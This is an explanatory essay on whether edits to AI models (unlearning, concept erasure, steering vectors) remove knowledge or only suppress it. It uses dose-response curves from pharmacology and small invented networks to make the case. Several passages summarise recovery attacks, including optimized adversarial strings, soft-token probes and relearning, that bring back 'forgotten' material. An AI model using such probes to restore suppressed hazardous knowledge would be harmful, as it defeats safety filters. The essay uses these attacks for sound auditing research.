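# Telling suppression from removal by the dose-response curve of a model edit

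## What the curve measures and what it is asked to decide

Developers sometimes edit a trained AI model so that it stops producing certain material, such as the style of a living painter, a private person's details or instructions for a weapon. If the material no longer appears, someone has to judge whether the edit removed it or only suppressed it. *Removal* means that the information or ability is gone, so the model acts as if it had never learned it. *Suppression* means that the output stops but the information or ability stays in the model, where a differently worded request or a little further training may bring it back. The purpose of the edit determines which one a developer needs. In *SoK*, a systematization of research on making language models forget, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) note that data protection law may demand removal, whereas a filter for harmful knowledge may need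 only suppression.

A model's ordinary output does not establish whether an edit removed a concept or only suppressed it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) considers an image generator edited to stop it drawing dogs. Given the prompt "image of a dog", it returns a well-formed picture of something else. An unedited generator does much the same with a meaningless string of letters, so the edited one may have lost all information about dogs. But the picture is equally consistent with a model that could still draw a dog and now avoids doing so when given the word.

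One proposed test is to vary the strength of the edit, called the *dose*, and measure the *response*, such as accuracy on the material to be forgotten. A *dose-response curve* plots the response against the dose with everything else held fixed. The terms come from pharmacology, where these curves helped to tell drugs that block a receptor from drugs that destroy it. The hope is that they can also help to tell edits that suppress what a model has learned from edits that remove it.

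### Three interventions and their doses

*Concept erasure* edits an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, person or style. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Some erasure methods change only the layers through which the prompt affects the picture, while others retrain the whole denoising network to avoid the concept. The dose may be the number of training steps or the size of the change to the weights, and the response is often the share of pictures in which a separate classifier detects the concept.

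*Unlearning* is further training or editing meant to undo what a model learned from chosen data, called the *forget set*. The data whose influence should remain form the *retain set*. The best-known method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to raise the model's prediction error on the forget set, usually with a second term in the training objective that keeps the error on the retain set low. Here the dose is the learning rate, the number of steps or the relative weight of the two terms.

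A *steering vector* is a direction that an operator adds to a model's internal activations while the model runs. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as h ← h + αv, where h is the activation at some layer, v is the vector and α is the coefficient, which serves as the dose. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on prompts that show a trait and subtract the average on prompts that do not. Since the weights never change, setting α back to zero restores the original model exactly, so when steering stops an output, it suppresses that output rather than removing it.

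Anyone who has both the original weights θ₀ and the edited weights θ₁ can also use the blending weight t as the dose. The blend (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁ gives a series of models between the two as t goes from 0 to 1.

These doses have no common unit, which limits what we can infer from a curve's shape. Doubling the number of training steps may not double the change in the model, since later steps may move the weights less. Any curve that only rises or only falls can be made into a straight line by stretching the dose axis unevenly. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, had this problem with units when comparing steering in ordinary chat with steering in tool-using agents. The half-way point of the curve moved by 886 units of α between the two settings for one model and by about 12 for another, but the two shifts were almost the same proportion of the chat dose.

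Pinto's measurements also show that testing a single dose is not enough to distinguish a shift of the curve along the dose axis from a change in its height. At one chosen dose, a Llama model and a Qwen model each responded to steering about as strongly in the agent setting as in chat, with ratios of 1.00 and 1.04. But their full curves had shifted in opposite directions, with the Llama model needing a larger dose as an agent and the Qwen model a much smaller one.

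### The shapes

In the simplest case, the response is proportional to the dose, so each further unit of editing changes the output by the same amount. If the curve levels off, most of the change happens at low doses. If it drops suddenly, the output shows no visible change over a long range of doses and then vanishes. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a sudden drop for blended weights in an image generator, where a classifier detected the target concept nearly 100% of the time across most blending weights, until detection fell to 0% at a point that differed between concepts.

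The response can also rise and then fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified model, and confirmed on eleven language models, that the probability of most individual next words rises to a peak and then declines as α grows. The total probability of the concept that the vector promotes follows an S-shaped curve instead. The curve's shape therefore depends on which response the experimenter plots, even for one intervention on one model. The same holds for unlearning. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that, in blends of original and unlearned language models, word-for-word overlap with the forgotten text fell earlier and more smoothly than broader measures of forgetting.

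At high doses the curve also reflects *collapse*, which is general damage to the model that lowers the target response along with everything else. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a model towards acting on its own instead of asking the user for help. At coefficients of 2 and 3, the model called tools such as code execution and web search far more often than it did without steering. Above 5, it made no tool calls of any kind in any scenario. A plot of only its requests for help would have shown them falling to zero, which could have been mistaken for complete success. A curve for the target therefore needs a second curve beside it, for abilities the edit was not meant to change.

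### Two standards for removal

To check whether a shape indicates removal, one needs some independent way of knowing that removal took place. Researchers use two.

One standard is that the edited model should be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a *retrained reference*, a model trained from the start on the training data D without the forget set F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should apply only to edits that meet this standard. Training involves chance, so the formal version compares distributions of models and requires the distance between them to stay below some tolerance. Yoon and colleagues leave open whether to measure that distance in the weights or in behaviour, and the choice matters a good deal.

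By the other standard, the information is presumably gone if every *recovery probe* fails. A recovery probe is an attempt to bring back the missing output through context, noise, steering or brief training (called *relearning*).

A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a newspaper demands the deletion of its report on a fire that ten other papers also covered. A model retrained without the report can still describe the fire, and so can a correctly unlearned model, which therefore meets the first standard but fails the second. Conversely, as Yoon and colleagues point out, a model that refuses every question on the subject scores perfectly on tests that count missing answers, though it behaves quite unlike the retrained model.

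In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs on text in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When both models were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The copying had therefore left some of the bilingual model's earlier Korean training in its weights, which only retraining revealed.

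Recovery also has a weakness, because a strong enough probe succeeds against any model. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe that optimizes a model's numerical input directly, without going through words. It elicited the "forgotten" text from both unlearned models and base models, and a single optimized input token could elicit 150 random characters. The text comes from the probe itself, so no model can meet the requirement, taken literally, that every recovery attempt fail.

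Yoon and colleagues suggest comparing an edited model's recovery with that of the retrained reference. On this reading, some influence remains if the missing output returns more readily than it does in a model that never saw the data. This seems the right way to join the two standards, though the reference itself varies. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts and retrained references without them. Repeating the retraining gave measurably different models, and a reference passed the full set of fixed thresholds for successful unlearning in only one of 45 combinations of model and random seed. Edited models that matched the reference on the phrasings used in training often still predicted reworded versions of the facts better than a model that had never learned them. *UNO* (2025) reports that the comparison also differed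 between datasets. After brief relearning, unlearned image generators recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces.

### What a method aims at and what it does

We cannot tell from a method's design whether it will remove knowledge or only suppress it. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by aim. *Removal-intended* methods try to eliminate the knowledge from the weights; most are gradient ascent or its variants. *Suppression-intended* methods accept that the knowledge may remain and control the output, for instance by training the model to reply "I don't know" or by pushing its internal representation of a forbidden topic towards a random direction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) had already warned that policy discussions treat the two aims as interchangeable.

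A method meant to remove knowledge from a model may only suppress it. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers added optimized strings of characters to their prompts and recovered 54% of the knowledge that gradient-ascent methods were supposed to have removed. They also review a finding that when an ordinary question appears next to one from the forget set, the unlearned model fails on both. Its internal representations of forget-set questions also lie far from those of comparable questions it has never seen. A model that had lost the material should treat these two kinds of question alike, but this one still distinguishes the forgotten material, and that distinction triggers the failure. Ren and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly suppress knowledge, and that no conclusive empirical test for removal exists.

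Researchers disagree about how to label the same method. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent as removal-intended, Yoon and colleagues list it under suppression of output likelihood, and Lu and colleagues place it among the methods that destroy a concept. A measurement that could show which label is correct would be useful.

### A quieter alarm and a dead sensor

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, makes the distinction precise. Suppose a smoke alarm that sounds in 84% of fires and for 16% of burnt toast begins to sound in only 16% of fires. Someone may have turned it down, so that it now needs much thicker smoke. Or the sensor may have failed, so that its readings vary at random and sometimes cross the old threshold by chance.

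The first fault is a *threshold shift*, which changes how much evidence the device needs before it responds but not how well it tells cases apart. The second is a loss of *sensitivity*. A model's sensitivity is how well its internal score separates cases with the target from cases without it. In the theory, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of hits (alarms in fires), F is the rate of false alarms, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The alarm began with a d′ of about 2. If someone turned it down, d′ is still about 2 and toast sets it off only about 0.1% of the time. If the sensor is dead, d′ is zero and toast sets it off 16% of the time, as often as fire does.

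In this simple setting, raising the threshold by some amount lowers the hit rate exactly as much as weakening the sensor's average response to fire by the same amount, until the sensitivity is used up. The two faults therefore produce the same dose-response curve for hits, and only the false alarms distinguish them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, a primer on the theory, add that when false alarms are near zero from the start, even they no longer distinguish the two faults. This is awkward for work on erasure, because a generator asked for a bicycle hardly ever draws a dog, before or after the edit.

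Language models show this kind of threshold shift. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested when models decide to call a tool. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although the first rarely called the tool and the second called it on most examples. Steering lowered a Mistral model's threshold for calling the tool, which raised its call rate from 37% to 55%. Dong and colleagues then trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the shift was stored in the weights, and found no significant change in sensitivity. An edit can therefore be permanent and entirely in the weights without removing anything.

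The analogy has limits. An edit can suppress an output by shifting the threshold, but it can also do the equivalent of cutting the wire between the sensor and the horn. The outputs then show no sensitivity even though the sensor still works, which is why the definition refers to the model's internal score. Collapse is like smashing the whole alarm, which destroys the sensor along with everything else.

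### The inference under test

This section examines the claim that the shape of the dose-response curve reveals whether an edit suppressed a behaviour or removed it. Lu and colleagues make a version of this claim for image generators, associating a nearly straight curve with destruction and a flattening one with avoidance. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) instead varies the strength of the attempt to bring a behaviour back. The dose at which the behaviour returns should rise if it was removed and stay the same if it was suppressed.

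For either version to work, removal must produce a shape that suppression and collapse do not. The alarm shows that this can fail even in a very simple system. It may not always fail, because real edits may change a model in more distinctive ways. The most useful cases are edits whose mechanism is known before anyone draws the curve. If an edit known to suppress produces the shape associated with removal, the shape alone cannot identify removal for that kind of edit and that response.

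## Drugs that block a receptor and drugs that destroy it

Pharmacologists have long worked with drugs whose mechanisms they know from chemistry. A *receptor* is a protein that detects a chemical signal, such as a hormone, and starts a response in the cell. An *agonist* is a drug that binds to the receptor and activates it, and an *antagonist* prevents agonists from doing so. Some antagonists stay on the receptor for a while and then leave. Others form a chemical bond with it that hardly ever breaks, so the cell has in effect lost the receptor for the length of an experiment. Because pharmacologists know which mechanism each drug uses, they can see how that mechanism changes the dose-response curve before trying to infer an unknown mechanism from a curve.

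These experiments vary the concentration of the agonist, shown on the horizontal axis, and the experimenter draws the curve again after adding an antagonist. If a model edit corresponds to the antagonist, then the agonist corresponds to whatever calls for the output, such as a prompt.

### The Hill equation

Most of these curves fit the Hill equation:

E = Emax [A]ⁿ / ([A]ⁿ + EC50ⁿ)

Here [A] is the concentration of the agonist and E is the response, such as the force of a muscle strip's contraction. Emax, the maximum effect, is the height at which the curve levels off. EC50 is the concentration that produces half of Emax. The exponent n, called the Hill slope, sets the curve's steepness. Raising the response from 10% to 90% of Emax takes an 81-fold increase in concentration when n = 1 and a ninefold increase when n = 2. Pharmacologists usually plot concentration on a logarithmic scale, which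 makes the curve S-shaped. On this scale, multiplying every concentration by the same factor shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape.

The case n = 1 follows from the simplest model of binding, in which one agonist molecule binds to one receptor. At equilibrium, molecules attach as often as they leave, and the law of mass action gives [A][R] = K_A[AR]. Here [A], [R] and [AR] are the concentrations of free agonist, free receptors and receptors bound to the agonist, and K_A is the dissociation constant, which is low for a drug that binds tightly. The share of receptors bound to the agonist is p = [A] / ([A] + K_A). If the response is proportional to p, it follows a Hill curve with a slope of 1 and an EC50 equal to K_A.

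A different slope does not identify a different mechanism. *The Relation Between Classical and Cooperative Models for Drug Action* (Colquhoun, 1973) reviews measurements on frog and crayfish muscle with slopes near 2. One explanation is that binding at one site makes binding at the next easier. But Colquhoun also worked out a model in which the slope reaches 1.8 without any interaction between sites. In this model, four subunits change shape independently, and a channel opens only when all four have changed. Colquhoun thought the curve's shape could not be analyzed in detail for a complex response such as muscle tension, because too much happens between the binding of the drug and the response.

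### Competition for the same site

A competitive antagonist, B, binds reversibly to the site that the agonist uses, and a receptor can hold only one of them at a time. Each receptor is now free, holding A or holding B, and the antagonist obeys its own equilibrium, [B][R] = K_B[BR]. Dividing [AR] by the total number of receptors gives the Gaddum equation:

p = [A] / ([A] + K_A(1 + [B]/K_B))

In the equation, the antagonist only multiplies K_A by a factor r = 1 + [B]/K_B, which pharmacologists call the *dose ratio*. Any response that used to require a concentration [A] of the agonist now requires r[A]. Since r is the same at every response level, the whole curve moves to the right on the logarithmic axis and keeps its maximum. Enough agonist will always displace the antagonist, so pharmacologists call this antagonism *surmountable*.

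Subtracting 1 from the dose ratio and taking logarithms gives the Schild equation:

log(r − 1) = log[B] − log K_B

An antagonist gives a dose ratio, r, of 2 when its concentration, [B], equals K_B, a ratio of 10 at nine times K_B, and a ratio of 100 at 99 times K_B. A plot of log(r − 1) against log[B] should therefore be a straight line with a slope of 1 that crosses zero where [B] equals K_B. *Murine startle mutant Nmf11 affects the structural stability of the glycine receptor* illustrates the usual procedure. The researchers measured glycine curves without strychnine, a poison that blocks this receptor, and with three concentrations of it. The slopes did not differ significantly from 1, so they fixed the slope at 1 and read off strychnine's K_B.

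This is called a *null method* because it compares only concentrations that produce equal responses. It requires that equal receptor activation always gives an equal response, but the steps between activation and response can take any form, so the method is reliable even in tissues that nobody fully understands. However, it can't distinguish between the models in a large class of different receptor models, which Colquhoun showed all predict the same results.

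The Schild slope can also be misleading. It may exceed 1 because the antagonist has not had time to reach equilibrium, or fall below 1 because the tissue absorbs the agonist. A slope of 1 does not prove that the two drugs share a site. An *allosteric* antagonist binds elsewhere on the receptor and can weaken the agonist's binding, which also moves the curve to the right. If it can weaken the binding at most 100-fold, it gives a dose ratio of 9.2 at nine times its K_B, where a true competitor gives 10, and few experiments could measure the difference. The shift stops growing only at much higher concentrations. Researchers still treat a slope of 1 as the sign of competition, as in *Predicting compounds that interact with the 2 known agonist-induced conformations*, a study of a receptor for adrenaline.

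### Taking receptors out of use

An irreversible antagonist leaves only a fraction q of the receptors working. If the response is proportional to the number of receptors that hold the agonist, the new curve is

E = q Emax [A] / ([A] + K_A)

The maximum response falls to a fraction q of its former height, and EC50 does not change. Adding more agonist cannot restore the maximum, because it cannot act on the destroyed receptors. Pharmacologists call this *insurmountable* antagonism.

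Benzilylcholine mustard is a drug of this kind. Reasbeck and Young (1973) exposed strips of muscle from guinea-pig intestine to it and found that the muscle's histamine receptors recovered at about 10⁻⁷ per second, so half of them would take 80 days to come back. Mepyramine, a reversible antihistamine, protected the receptors completely when present during the exposure, which is good evidence that the mustard attacks the site where histamine binds.

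A competitor moves the dose-response curve to the right and an irreversible antagonist lowers it, so the curve's shape can distinguish them when the response is proportional to the number of receptors in use. In many tissues, the response is not proportional.

### Spare receptors

In the mid-1950s Robert Stephenson and Mark Nickerson recognised that some tissues respond fully when the agonist occupies only a small share of their receptors. *Quantification of signal amplification for receptors* (Buchwald, 2025) gives two examples. Histamine produces nearly the full contraction of guinea-pig intestine at about 2% occupancy, and adrenaline produces half of its maximum effect on the force of the rat heart at about the same occupancy. Each active receptor sets off a cascade of reactions inside the cell that multiplies the signal until a later step reaches its limit.

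The receptors beyond the necessary number became known as *spare receptors*. Buchwald objects to the name because it suggests that the cell holds a separate pool in reserve, whereas every receptor is equally likely to bind the drug. Their number is also hard to define. In one of Buchwald's illustrations, the response reaches 95% of its maximum at 15% occupancy and 99% at 50% occupancy, and most experiments could not distinguish those two responses.

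Stephenson described the effect by writing the response as R = f(ep), where p is occupancy, f is an unknown function that belongs to the tissue, and e is the drug's *efficacy*, meaning its power to activate a receptor once bound. Black and Leff (1983), in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism*, replaced this with a model that needs one parameter fewer. It has two steps. The agonist binds according to the law of mass action, so that [AR] = R_T[A] / (K_A + [A]), where R_T is the total concentration of receptors. The tissue then responds to [AR] along a second curve that also levels off:

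E = E_m[AR] / (K_E + [AR])

E_m is the largest response the tissue can give, and K_E is the concentration of agonist-bound receptors that produces half of it. According to *Ligand bias in receptor tyrosine kinase signaling*, the form of this second step comes from experiments, which often show such a relation between activated receptors and response. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

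E = E_m τ[A] / (K_A + (1 + τ)[A]), with τ = R_T / K_E

The maximum is therefore E_m τ/(1 + τ), and EC50 is K_A/(1 + τ). A high τ means the tissue has many more receptors than it needs. Destroying a fraction of the receptors lowers τ by the same fraction and leaves E_m and K_A unchanged.

Take a tissue with τ = 100 and remove its receptors in steps:

| Receptors left | τ | Maximum, % of E_m | EC50, as a multiple of K_A | Rise in EC50 |
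|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 99.0 | 0.0099 | none |
| 10% | 10 | 90.9 | 0.091 | 9.2-fold |
| 1% | 1 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 50.5-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 91.8-fold |

Losing 90% of the receptors hardly lowers the maximum but moves the curve to the right by nearly a factor of ten. A competitor at nine times its K_B would do almost the same. If x is [A]/K_A, the response is 10x/(1 + 11x) after destruction and 10x/(1 + 10.1x) with the competitor. At x = 0.1 the responses are 47.6% and 49.8%. An experimenter who measured only the lower half of the curve could not tell the two apart, and even with the full curve would have to rely on a difference of about eight percentage points at the top.

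At low concentrations the response is close to E_m τ[A]/K_A, which depends only on the ratio of τ to K_A. Destruction lowers τ and competition raises the apparent K_A, so a tenfold fall in τ has the same effect there as a tenfold rise in the apparent K_A. Only the upper part of the curve differs depending on which one changed.

The choice of response to measure matters as much as the range of doses. Buchwald analysed an experiment on a muscarinic acetylcholine receptor that measured two responses along one pathway. The early response, at the protein that the receptor activates directly, was amplified only 1.6-fold relative to receptor occupancy. The later response, a rise in the cell's calcium, was amplified about 14,000-fold. With these figures, Buchwald's equations imply that losing 90% of the receptors would cut the maximum of the early response to about 15% and raise its EC50 only 1.5-fold.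 The maximum of the calcium response would stay above 99.9%, while its EC50 would rise tenfold. The same treatment of the same cells would therefore look like receptor destruction if the experimenter measured the early response, but like competition for the receptor if they measured calcium.

### Estimating the loss from the curves

Robert Furchgott turned spare receptors to use in the 1960s. The method is to measure an agonist's curve, inactivate some of the receptors, measure the curve again and compare concentrations that give equal responses. Buchwald (2022), in *Quantification of receptor binding from response data obtained at different receptor levels*, reduces the calculation to a formula for the surviving fraction:

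q = (E′max / EC50′) / (Emax / EC50)

The primes mark values after the treatment. In the worked example, the fall in the maximum and the rise in EC50 together give exactly q = 0.1, but neither change would give that value alone.

However, the formula assumes that receptors were lost and cannot be used to test whether they were. A purely competitive antagonist with a dose ratio of 10 also gives q = 0.1, even though every receptor is intact. The companion formula for K_A has the difference between the two maxima in its denominator, so it becomes unstable when the maxima are close, which is also when the two mechanisms look alike. When Buchwald applied it to simulated data with very similar maxima, the estimated dissociation constant was about 2.6 times too high.

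The method works fairly well with a treatment known to be irreversible. Buchwald used only the response curves from rabbit heart tissue exposed to benzilylcholine mustard to estimate an agonist's dissociation constant. The estimate was about 4.5 micromolar, and a direct binding measurement gave 4.0. The fraction of receptors that survived was less certain. After the stronger of two treatments, Buchwald calculated about 6%, while the original analysis gave 2%.

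### A competitor that leaves too slowly

The opposite mistake is to take a competitive antagonist for an irreversible one. The Gaddum equation assumes equilibrium, which takes time to reach. In a typical experiment the antagonist is already on the receptors when the agonist arrives, and the response may peak within minutes. If the antagonist takes longer than that to leave, its receptors are unavailable to the agonist for the whole measurement, and the maximum falls as if they had been destroyed.

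*Bioluminescence Resonance Energy Transfer Based G Protein-Activation Assay to Probe Duration* reports an experiment on a histamine receptor. The researchers gave cells an antagonist for an hour, added an agonist, and measured the response either at once or after ten minutes. In the immediate measurement, pitolisant and PF-03654746 lowered the maximum response. After ten minutes with one of the agonists, pitolisant had become fully surmountable and PF-03654746 nearly so. At both times, a third antagonist, iodophenpropit, shifted the curve without lowering its maximum. The cells, the receptor and the drugs were the same throughout, so only the waiting time can explain why the curves for the first two drugs changed shape.

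A tissue's receptor reserve also affects this error. Suppose that half of an antagonist leaves its receptors in ten minutes and the experimenter measures the response after five. Even with unlimited agonist, only about 29% of the blocked receptors become free by then. In a tissue with τ = 100, that 29% would produce 97% of E_m, and the antagonism would look competitive. With τ = 1, the maximum would fall from 50% to 23% of E_m. Receptor destruction likewise looks like ordinary competition when the reserve is large and lowers the maximum when it is small.

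The two kinds of antagonist differ in how far they lower the maximum response. *Kinetic analysis of endogenous β2‐adrenoceptor‐mediated cAMP GloSensor™ responses in HEK293 cells* describes cells with few spare receptors, in which carvedilol, propranolol and another competitive antagonist lowered the maximum only to a plateau, which more antagonist did not lower further. Slow release should produce this plateau, because once the antagonist occupies practically every receptor, the response depends on how many come free in the time allowed. An irreversible antagonist has no such plateau and can abolish the response.

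### How pharmacologists separate the explanations

The easiest remedy is to measure more curves. As the concentration of a competitor rises, the dose ratio grows without limit and the maximum stays the same, but as more receptors are destroyed in the tissue of the worked example, the dose ratio never exceeds 101 and the maximum eventually collapses. Curves at several levels of damage can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that one pair of curves cannot. Software can also fit all the curves at once. GraphPad, a maker of statistics programs, describes a procedure for receptor loss in which each curve has its own τ and all of them share the other parameters. If no shared set fits, receptor loss alone does not explain the data.

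Testing a weaker agonist also helps distinguish the two kinds of drug. Suppose a weaker agonist has a τ of 1 in the same tissue. Destroying 90% of the receptors would cut its maximum from 50% to 9%, while the strong agonist would still reach 91%. A competitor with a dose ratio of 10 would shift both curves to tenfold higher doses without lowering either maximum.

Washout is a more direct test, in which the experimenter rinses away the unbound antagonist and sees whether the response returns. Recovery within minutes rules out destruction, but a lack of recovery does not prove it. *Pharmacological Profile of Nociceptin/Orphanin FQ Receptors Interacting with G-Proteins and β-Arrestins 2* compares two antagonists of an opioid-related receptor in mouse tissue. The effect of UFP-101 disappeared at once on washing, but that of SB-612111 was unchanged after three hours of repeated rinsing, even though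 SB-612111 is a competitive antagonist. In cells, it lowered the maximum response when the agonist had five minutes to act, but the pattern was essentially competitive when the agonist had fifteen minutes. Over very long periods, the response may also return after the original receptors have been destroyed, because living cells make new ones. Relearning, a counterpart of washout in language models, has both weaknesses.

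A binding experiment measures the receptors directly instead of the tissue's response. The experimenter adds a radioactively labelled drug that attaches to the receptor and measures how much the tissue holds. Destroying receptors reduces the number of binding sites. With a competitor, the number stays the same but more labelled drug is needed to fill them, provided the experiment runs long enough for a slow competitor to leave the receptors.

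How tightly a drug appears to bind depends partly on what the receptor does afterwards. *Stephenson, affinity and efficacy in 2005* (Colquhoun, 2005) considers a receptor that binds an agonist with dissociation constant K and then switches to an active form with equilibrium constant E. A binding experiment on this receptor gives an apparent dissociation constant of K/(1 + E), because the switch keeps the drug bound. If E is 9, the agonist appears to bind ten times more tightly than it does in the first step alone. Stephenson's theory assumed that occupancy depends only on binding, and Colquhoun concludes that the methods Stephenson and Furchgott proposed for separating binding from efficacy do not work. This objection does not affect the count of binding sites, but it does invalidate an estimate of K_A from Furchgott's method, at least as a measure of the first binding step. Colquhoun recommends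 writing down an explicit mechanism, even an oversimplified one, and checking intuitions against it.

### Where the analogy with models is weak

A Schild plot has a slope of 1 when two drugs bind reversibly to the same site, because their binding follows the law of mass action. Edits to a neural network follow no comparable law, so there is no basis for predicting how a steering coefficient or a number of training steps should shift a model's curve. A slope of 1 for a model edit would therefore be a coincidence, and a slope of 2 would not be evidence against suppression.

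An antagonist's K_B is a property of the drug and the receptor, so it should be the same in different tissues, but the doses of model edits have no common unit. A model also has no known set of identical parts that could be counted like receptors. Knowledge of a subject may be spread across many overlapping parts of the weights, so the surviving fraction q and τ have no agreed counterparts in a model.

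The problem of receptor reserve does apply to model edits, because it can arise wherever a response levels off. If a model has more internal evidence for a concept than its output requires, an edit could remove most of that evidence before the output changed. A long flat stretch in the dose-response curve would therefore not show that the information was intact.

Most tests of model edits also fix the prompt and raise only the strength of the edit, which corresponds to fixing the agonist and adding more antagonist. In the operational model, this experiment cannot distinguish blocking from destruction even in principle. With the agonist at K_A and τ = 100, destroying 90% of the receptors lowers the response to 83.3%, and so does a competitor at 18 times its K_B. For every degree of destruction, some concentration of competitor has exactly the same effect, so stretching the dose axis turns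 either curve into the other. Testing a second level of agonist distinguishes the two mechanisms. At ten times K_A, the response is 90.1% after the destruction and 97.2% with the competitor. An experimenter can do the same in a small network by varying both the edit and the strength of the input that drives the output.

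## A small network whose hidden feature can be traced

Two different edits can produce exactly the same dose-response curve, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a unit in a network responds to a target with probability

P = σ(8x − 4), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the strength of the cue, such as how plainly a prompt asks for the target. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The unit's *gain*, 8, sets how strongly the cue drives the response, and its *bias*, −4, sets the threshold. The unit responds 1.8% of the time with no cue, 50% at x = 0.5, and 98.2% at x = 1.

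An experimenter can edit this unit with a strength a between 0 and 1. Suppressing the response means subtracting 8a inside the sigmoid, which raises the threshold without changing the gain. Removing the unit's sensitivity to the cue means multiplying the gain by (1 − a), so the cue has no effect at a = 1.

Suppression: P = σ(8x − 4 − 8a)

Removal: P = σ(8(1 − a)x − 4)

At x = 1 both formulas become σ(4 − 8a). The response is 0.982 at a = 0, 0.5 at a = 0.5 and 0.018 at a = 1, whichever edit the experimenter made, so more data at this cue would not show which edit it was. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026), on inferring mechanisms from data, calls a quantity *structurally non-identifiable* if even noise-free measurements of the output cannot determine it.

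At any fixed cue x₀, not just x = 1, removal of strength a gives the same response as suppression of strength ax₀. The two curves therefore differ only by a stretch of the dose axis, as they did for the two kinds of drug.

### Varying the edit and the cue together

A second cue separates the two edits. At a = 1 and x = 2, the suppressed unit responds with probability 0.982, compared with 0.018 for the unit with no gain.

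| Edit strength a | Either edit, x = 1 | Suppression, x = 2 | Removal, x = 2 | Cue for a 50% response, suppression | Cue for a 50% response, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.881 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | >0.999 | 0.982 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.119 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1.50 | none |

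The last two columns come from setting the expression inside the sigmoid to zero, which gives the cue needed for a 50% response. Under suppression that cue is 0.5 + a, so a strong enough cue always restores the response. Under removal it is 0.5/(1 − a), which grows without limit as a approaches 1. Suppression shifts the response curve along the cue axis without changing its shape, much like the parallel shift tested for in a Schild analysis, whereas removal makes the curve flatter.

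The experimenter still has to choose the doses and cues carefully. At a = 0.5, both edits give a 50% response at the same cue, and the curves differ only in steepness. At a = 0.25, a cue of 2 is too strong to distinguish the edits, because both units respond almost every time.

False alarms also distinguish the edits, as they did for the smoke alarm. With no cue, full suppression lowers the response rate from 1.8% to about six in a million, while removal leaves it at 1.8%. But the experimenter would need about 165 trials without a cue for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false alarm from the unit with no gain.

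A real edit may do some of both. Suppose it subtracts 8s and also cuts the gain by a share r. At x = 1 the expression inside the sigmoid is 4 − 8(r + s), which gives only the sum of r and s. At x = 2 it is 12 − 16r − 8s. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the remaining gain, 8(1 − r), which determines r, and either expression then gives s. Identifying the mechanism here therefore requires sweeping the cue as well as the edit.

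Similar equations describe real systems. *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways* models a neuron's output as σ(g·wx + b), where g mainly affects the slope and b affects only the threshold. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) varied both the steering of language models and the number of examples in the prompt, which served as the cue. They found that steering shifted the curve sideways.

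The two-way sweep works in the invented example because there are only two candidates. If we add a second unit that reads the same cue and subtracts 8ax from the first, the response becomes σ(8x − 8ax − 4). This equals the formula for removal at every dose and cue, so no measurement of inputs and outputs alone can distinguish this circuit from removal. Yet the original unit still has its full gain, and deleting the second unit would restore the response completely.

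Unlearning may create something similar in language models. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined two models with about three billion parameters each before and after unlearning facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence on the forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. Under most common methods, the larger change was an increase in the influence of neurons that lowered this probability. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the neurons that raised it should have lost influence. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the opposing influence grows as the cue gets stronger, as it does in the invented circuit, but their result is a good reason to examine the inside of a network as well as its outputs.

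### Sixteen features in four dimensions

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough to trace one feature from input to output. It is an *autoencoder*, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input x is a list of sixteen numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others, with a magnitude between 0.2 and 1, and an absent feature has the value zero. The network computes

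h = Ex and x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

The encoder E compresses the sixteen numbers into a hidden state h of four numbers, and the decoder U and the biases b turn h into sixteen outputs. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each feature has its own column in E, which is the direction that feature moves the hidden state.

Four dimensions have room for only four perpendicular directions, so sixteen features must share them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this sharing, called *superposition*, in small networks of the same type. For an extreme case, Samanta and colleagues gave two features, A and B, columns of length 0.2 that point in opposite directions, and held the encoder fixed. A strong A then moves the hidden state along a line in the opposite direction from a strong B.

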